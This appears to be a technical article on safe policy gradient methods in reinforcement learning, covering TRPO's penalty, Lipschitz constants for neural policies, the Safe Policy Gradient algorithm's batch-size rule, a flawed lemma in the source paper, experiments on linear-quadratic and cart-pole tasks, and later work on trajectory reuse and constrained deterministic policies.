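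Finding the largest divergence means checking every state, which is intractable when there are many states or they are continuous, as *Mirror Learning* (2022) points out. Schulman and colleagues also found that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and keeps the average divergence below a limit the user chooses. The proof no longer covers TRPO, but its performance tended to rise steadily as it learned to control simulated walking robots and play Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that there is a limit to how much such a step can lower performance, which is weaker than a guarantee that performance will not fall.

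The smoothing-policy theory covers fewer policies, but an engineer can calculate its penalty before learning starts. For a Gaussian policy with fixed σ, the TRPO penalty is also easy to bound, because the KL divergence is at most M²‖Δθ‖²/(2σ²). Substituting this into the 2022 paper's version of the bound gives a penalty γ/(1−γ) times as large as the one from L⋆, or nine times as large at γ = 0.9.

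*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) reports that most modern algorithms rely on heuristics for steady improvement because rigorous methods often require too much computation, especially in real-time systems. It gives proximal policy optimization (PPO), TRPO's simpler successor, as an example. *Mirror Learning* notes that PPO does not reliably limit the size of an update, yet it stabilises training on a wide range of tasks.

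### Neural networks

The constants in the table are for policies with features chosen in advance and a fixed σ. σ has to be fixed because L grows with 1/σ², so no single L would work if the agent could keep making its policy less random. Papini and others studied Gaussian policies with an adjustable σ in a separate 2020 paper.

A neural network learns its own features, and *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* offers only a preliminary analysis of that case. Suppose that a network computes the mean of a Gaussian policy. If G limits the length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and H limits the size of its matrix of second derivatives, the sharper constant becomes

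L⋆ = R/(1−γ)² × [2G²/σ² + 0.80H/σ]

With fixed features, G equals M and H is zero, which recovers the value in the table. The paper suggests using activation functions with bounded derivatives, such as tanh, to keep G and H finite. These are not enough on their own, because in a network that computes w₂·tanh(w₁s), the derivative with respect to w₁ is proportional to w₂, so it is unbounded unless w₂ is bounded.

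*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) therefore assumes bounded weights as well as smooth activations, and argues that the restriction is mild because a programmer can clip the weights to an arbitrarily large range. That is reasonable in a proof that needs only some finite constant. But a safe step size depends on the constant's size, and a huge range of weights would make the permitted step too small to be useful.

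*Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) gives explicit formulas for a network with one hidden layer. One term in the limit on how fast the network's output can change is proportional to the square of the largest allowed weight, so doubling that weight can make the limit four times as large.

Other recent guarantees assume a limit on curvature instead of calculating one. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves monotonic improvement for CAPO, a method for training language models, assuming that both the curvature and the length of each candidate step are bounded. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) proves that one update can raise the reward and lower a separate measure of risk, again assuming smoothness over a bounded set of parameters. An engineer applying such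 a theorem to a real network would still need a value for L, and the guarantee would fail if that value were too low.

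## The Safe Policy Gradient algorithm: when to stop collecting data, and what the tests showed

With a fixed batch size, the safe step size shrinks to zero as the gradient gets smaller, and learning stops. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* therefore chooses the batch size and step size together. As in 2017, the aim is the largest guaranteed improvement per trajectory.

Let x = K/(√N‖ĝ‖) be the error limit as a fraction of the length of the estimated gradient. The best step size for a given batch is (1−x)/L, which guarantees an improvement of ‖ĝ‖²(1−x)²/(2L). Since N = K²/(x²‖ĝ‖²), the guaranteed improvement per trajectory is

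‖ĝ‖⁴ / (2LK²) × x²(1−x)²

This is greatest at x = ½, so the agent should collect data until the error limit is half the length of the estimate. The settings and the guarantee are then

α = 1/(2L)

N = 4K² / ‖ĝ‖², rounded up

guaranteed improvement = ‖ĝ‖² / (8L)

The step size is half the best one for an exact gradient. A step size of 1/L would also be safe with this batch, but its guaranteed improvement is zero. The 2017 method keeps collecting data until the error limit is 28% of the largest component, because it uses the error to increase the penalty as well as to reduce the gain. For the same K and the same gradient size, the new rule needs less than a third as many trajectories.

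### The loop

The Safe Policy Gradient algorithm (SPG) gets round the circular formula for N, which contains ĝ, by building the batch gradually:

1. Run one trajectory under the current policy and add it to the batch.
2. Recompute ĝ from the whole batch.
3. If N is still below 4K²/‖ĝ‖², go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, add ĝ/(2L) to the parameters, discard the batch and start again.

SPG checks repeatedly whether to stop, and an error limit that holds with 95% probability at any one check may well fail at one of several thousand. SPG also stops when the gradient estimate is long, which is when chance is most likely to have lengthened it. The algorithm therefore allows a failure probability of only δₖ/(i(i+1)) at check i of update k. The fractions ½, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the probability that the limit fails at even one check is at most δₖ, however long the loop runs.

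The user can divide an overall δ among the updates in the same way, giving update k a share of δ/(k(k+1)), or divide it equally if the number of updates is known in advance. The guarantee then covers the whole learning process.

Dividing δ in this way is practical only because K grows very slowly as δ falls. The paper assumes K = C√(d ln(6/δ)), where d is the number of parameters and C depends on the task and the policy, and it proves that this holds for Gaussian and softmax policies. With Chebyshev's inequality, K² is proportional to 1/δ, so the required batch would grow roughly with the square of the number of checks, and the agent might never collect enough data to meet it. The version of SPG in Papini's thesis used Chebyshev's inequality with the same δ at every check, and Papini acknowledges in a footnote that a rigorous analysis would need more.

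The loop ends because the error limit keeps shrinking while the true gradient g stays the same. Once the limit falls to a third of ‖g‖, the estimate must be at least two-thirds of ‖g‖ long, so the limit is at most half the estimate's length and the agent stops collecting data. From this, the paper proves that the expected batch size is finite whenever g is not zero. The bound on the expected batch size grows with 1/‖g‖² times a logarithm, so halving the gradient slightly more than quadruples the bound. At an exact optimum, where g is zero, the agent would probably collect data forever. This is safe, since no update could improve the policy, but it means SPG has no natural end.

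### A worked batch size

For a Gaussian policy and the G(PO)MDP estimator, with trajectories of T steps,

K = (4MR/σ) × [1 − γᵀ − Tγᵀ(1−γ)] / (1−γ)² × √(14d ln(6/δ))

With one parameter, T = 10, γ = 0.9 and R = M = σ = 1, the middle factor is about 30.3. For a single check at δ = 0.05, the square root is about 8.2, so K ≈ 991 and N ≈ 3.9 million/‖ĝ‖². REINFORCE would need 4.6 times as many trajectories.

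Dividing δ over repeated checks raises these numbers considerably. The table shows the approximate batch size for one update with δₖ = 0.05.

| Length of ĝ | Single check | Check after every trajectory | Check after every 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39,000 | 243,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 3.9 million | 32 million | 24 million |

Checking less often helps because δ has to cover fewer checks. The paper suggests collecting trajectories in small groups, though mainly to make the first estimates less erratic.

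These figures are for a task that ends after ten steps. If the task continues indefinitely, stopping each trajectory at step ten biases the gradient estimate. The paper describes an estimator that removes this bias by drawing a random length for each trajectory. But its K is about 12.5 times as large in this example, so the batch would have to be about 157 times as large.

### Checking the proof

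The safety proof requires only that the error limit hold at every check. If it does, the error when the loop stops is at most ‖ĝ‖/2, and the improvement bound for estimated gradients gives an improvement of at least ‖ĝ‖²/(8L). The printed proof gives the error limit at check i as K/i, a misprint for K/√i.

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* also claims that the estimate is unbiased when the loop stops, so that on average it equals the true gradient. The claim rests on Lemma 22, which appears to be false as printed. The lemma concerns a sequence of random values, each averaging zero given the earlier ones. It states that the value at the stopping time also averages zero if the expected stopping time is finite and the values are not too large on average.

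A coin gives a counterexample. Suppose heads scores +1 and tails scores −1, and a fair coin is tossed until the first heads. The expected number of tosses is two and each toss has an expected score of zero, so the conditions hold, but the last score is always +1. The proof wrongly applies a standard theorem to the toss before the last one. That theorem covers only stopping rules that a person could follow without seeing the future, and nobody can tell that a toss is the second to last until the next toss lands.

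The paper makes a second error in applying the lemma. It assumes that the error of each running average has mean zero given the earlier trajectories. But a running average includes past errors, so if the first 99 trajectories gave too high an estimate, the average over 100 will probably be too high as well.

The gradient estimate when SPG stops collecting data is probably too long on average, because a batch tends to end early when chance has lengthened the estimate. This bias does not affect the safety guarantee, which needs the estimator to be unbiased only for batches of a fixed size. The bias would matter in a proof of how fast SPG converges if the proof used a theorem that assumes unbiased updates.

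### The linear-quadratic test

The first experiment in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* compares SPG with the 2017 algorithm, called AdaBatch in the paper, on a one-parameter task like the heat pump. States and actions lie between −1 and 1, and the constants are the same as in the worked example. Each algorithm started from θ = 0 and ran five times, with an overall δ of 0.05. SPG checked its batch after every 100 trajectories, and AdaBatch used the empirical Bernstein inequality.

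SPG and AdaBatch both improved monotonically, and SPG converged faster. The paper attributes this mostly to SPG's step size, which was more than 100 times AdaBatch's in most updates. SPG usually used larger batches, except early in learning. A variant of SPG with twice the step size reached a good policy sooner, but ordinary SPG performed better in the long run.

The theory accounts for only part of the difference in step size. SPG's step size was 1/(2L⋆) = 0.0025, about eight times the constant step size of about 0.0003 that the 2017 formulas would give. Most of that factor comes from the sharper constant L⋆, since with the original L, SPG's step size would have been only about 25% larger than the 2017 constant. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the Bernstein version of AdaBatch, which shortens its steps when its error limit is large compared with the gradient.

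In an earlier test, reported in the thesis, Papini ran SPG with the original L and Chebyshev's inequality on the same task, and AdaBatch was faster. The 2022 result therefore shows that SPG benefits from better constants, but not that its way of choosing the batch size is better than AdaBatch's.

### Baseline and milestone constraints

Monotonic improvement is a demanding requirement, and *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* offers two weaker ones. Under a baseline constraint, no policy may perform worse than a fraction λ of a known policy's performance, for example that of the controller the agent is replacing. Under a milestone constraint, the reference is the best policy so far:

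J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ λ × max J(θⱼ), over all j up to k

At λ = 1 this constraint is at least as strict as monotonic improvement, and at λ = 0.9 performance may fall to 90% of its best level. The formula makes sense only when performance is positive. The heat pump's performance J was −3.90, and 0.9 times that is −3.51, so λ = 0.9 would require an improvement instead of allowing a decline.

Let Δ be the drop in performance that the constraint currently allows. The modified algorithm uses a step size of 1/L and stops collecting data when

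K/√N ≤ ‖ĝ‖/2 + LΔ/‖ĝ‖

The new second term grows as the gradient shrinks, and the right-hand side is never less than √(2LΔ). An update therefore never requires more than K²/(2LΔ) trajectories if the agent is allowed to get slightly worse, though this limit rises as K slowly grows. The agent's true performance is unknown, so the agent must also estimate Δ cautiously from the recorded rewards.

### The cart-pole test

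The second experiment applied the milestone constraint to cart-pole, a standard benchmark in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 100 steps. The experiment used a softmax policy, a step size of 1/L⋆, the empirical Bernstein inequality and an overall δ of 0.2. The researchers ran SPG five times at each of three λ values (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4) and compared it with ordinary G(PO)MDP, which used the same step size and a fixed batch of 100 trajectories.

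A looser constraint gave faster learning, and the batch size levelled off, as expected from the ceiling. Performance never fell below the threshold with λ = 0.1, the setting for which the paper plots it. But ordinary G(PO)MDP, which had no safeguard, did not oscillate significantly either, so the experiment cannot show that the safeguard prevented any harm. Both algorithms used the same cautious step size, which alone may have been enough to keep learning stable. The paper concludes that its settings are still too conservative.

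The thresholds were also very low. With γ = 0.9, J cannot exceed 10, and keeping the pole up for just five steps gives 4.1. A policy would have to drop the pole after about four steps to violate even the strictest of the three constraints. This is hard to do because the pole starts almost upright.

The paper describes the threshold for λ = 0.1 as 90% of the best performance so far, but its formula gives 10%. The authors probably intended the formula, since they also say that λ = 0 corresponds to G(PO)MDP without a safeguard.

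A test in the thesis comes closer to showing a benefit. On a linear-quadratic task with a three-dimensional state, Papini made G(PO)MDP oscillate by setting its step size to 1.3. A "semi-safe" version of SPG, which assumes that gradient errors are normally distributed, prevented the oscillations. However, G(PO)MDP with a fixed step size of 0.13 and 100 trajectories per update also improved monotonically, and it converged much faster than the semi-safe version. The best remaining argument for calculating the step size in advance is that an engineer who found that setting by trial and error would have risked the oscillations.

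### Relaxing the requirement instead of the algorithm

The conclusion of *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* calls the contribution "mostly theoretical". The worst-case constants are easy to compute but can be very large, which would make SPG too cautious for most problems of interest.

Papini discusses this gap between theory and practice in the thesis. SPG's step size is of the kind used to prove that gradient methods converge, which practitioners seldom use. Unlike TRPO's designers, Papini would rather keep the algorithm exact and weaken the safety requirement, because the user can then decide how much safety to give up. The milestone constraint follows this approach.

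### Adaptive exploration

SPG keeps σ fixed. A larger σ makes actions more random, which allows longer steps but lowers reward, so an agent that follows the gradient of J may reduce σ too early and then learn slowly. In *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration*, Papini, Battistello and Restelli (2020) gave σ its own objective, which accounts for its effect on both learning speed and the quality of the final policy. Their method, which is limited to Gaussian policies, changes σ during learning and still guarantees a stable improvement in the original performance measure. The thesis chapter based on this work also covers guarantees that allow performance to worsen by a bounded amount.

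Papini returned to the subject in 2025, without Restelli, in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, written with Montenegro, Mussi and other colleagues. They study how an agent can change its randomness in phases and end with a policy that has none. Their guarantees cover convergence, meaning where learning ends up, but not whether each update improves the policy.

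### Reusing old trajectories

SPG discards its batch after every update, even though a short step barely changes the policy and the old trajectories are still informative. In *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025), Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues, including Papini, present RT-PG, an algorithm that keeps the trajectories from the last ω updates. It weights each trajectory by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. A few weights can be very large, so RT-PG limits them by averaging each weight with 1. This introduces a small bias, which the researchers control in their analysis.

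The method keeps one part of SPG, a limit on the gradient error that holds with high probability. The limit now shrinks with the square root of Nω, the total number of trajectories in use, instead of the square root of N. If the agent reuses all its trajectories, the number it needs to bring the average squared gradient length below ε grows roughly with 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary policy gradient methods. A target ten times stricter therefore requires about ten times as much data instead of a hundred. On cart-pole, with a window of eight updates, G(PO)MDP needed about 6.5 to 7 times as many trajectories as RT-PG to reach the same performance.

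RT-PG's theorem concerns a policy picked at random from all those the agent used, so individual updates may still make the policy worse. The theorem assumes a limit on the score that holds for every action, which excludes ordinary Gaussian policies with unbounded actions. It also assumes a known limit D on how much the trajectory distributions of any two policies can differ. In principle, an error limit of this kind could replace K/√N in SPG's stopping rule. But D is unknown in practice, and in their experiments Montenegro and colleagues replace it with estimates, which the theorem does not cover.

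### Constraints and deterministic policies

Monotonic improvement also assumes that a single reward captures every danger. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025), which Papini co-wrote, instead uses a constrained Markov decision process, with a separate cost and limit for each danger. Its algorithm, C-PG, gives each cost a weight, raises that weight while the policy exceeds the limit, and adjusts the policy to balance the reward against the weighted costs. When training ends, the engineer switches off the policy's randomness, because real applications often require predictable, traceable behaviour.

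The paper proves that C-PG converges to the best policy that meets all the limits, and that this also holds for the deterministic policy under suitable conditions on the noise. The proof assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that the gradient can be small only near a global optimum. The guarantee applies to the last policy, not just to an average over the run. C-PG may still exceed a limit during training, so an engineer training on the real machine would need some other protection until learning has finished.
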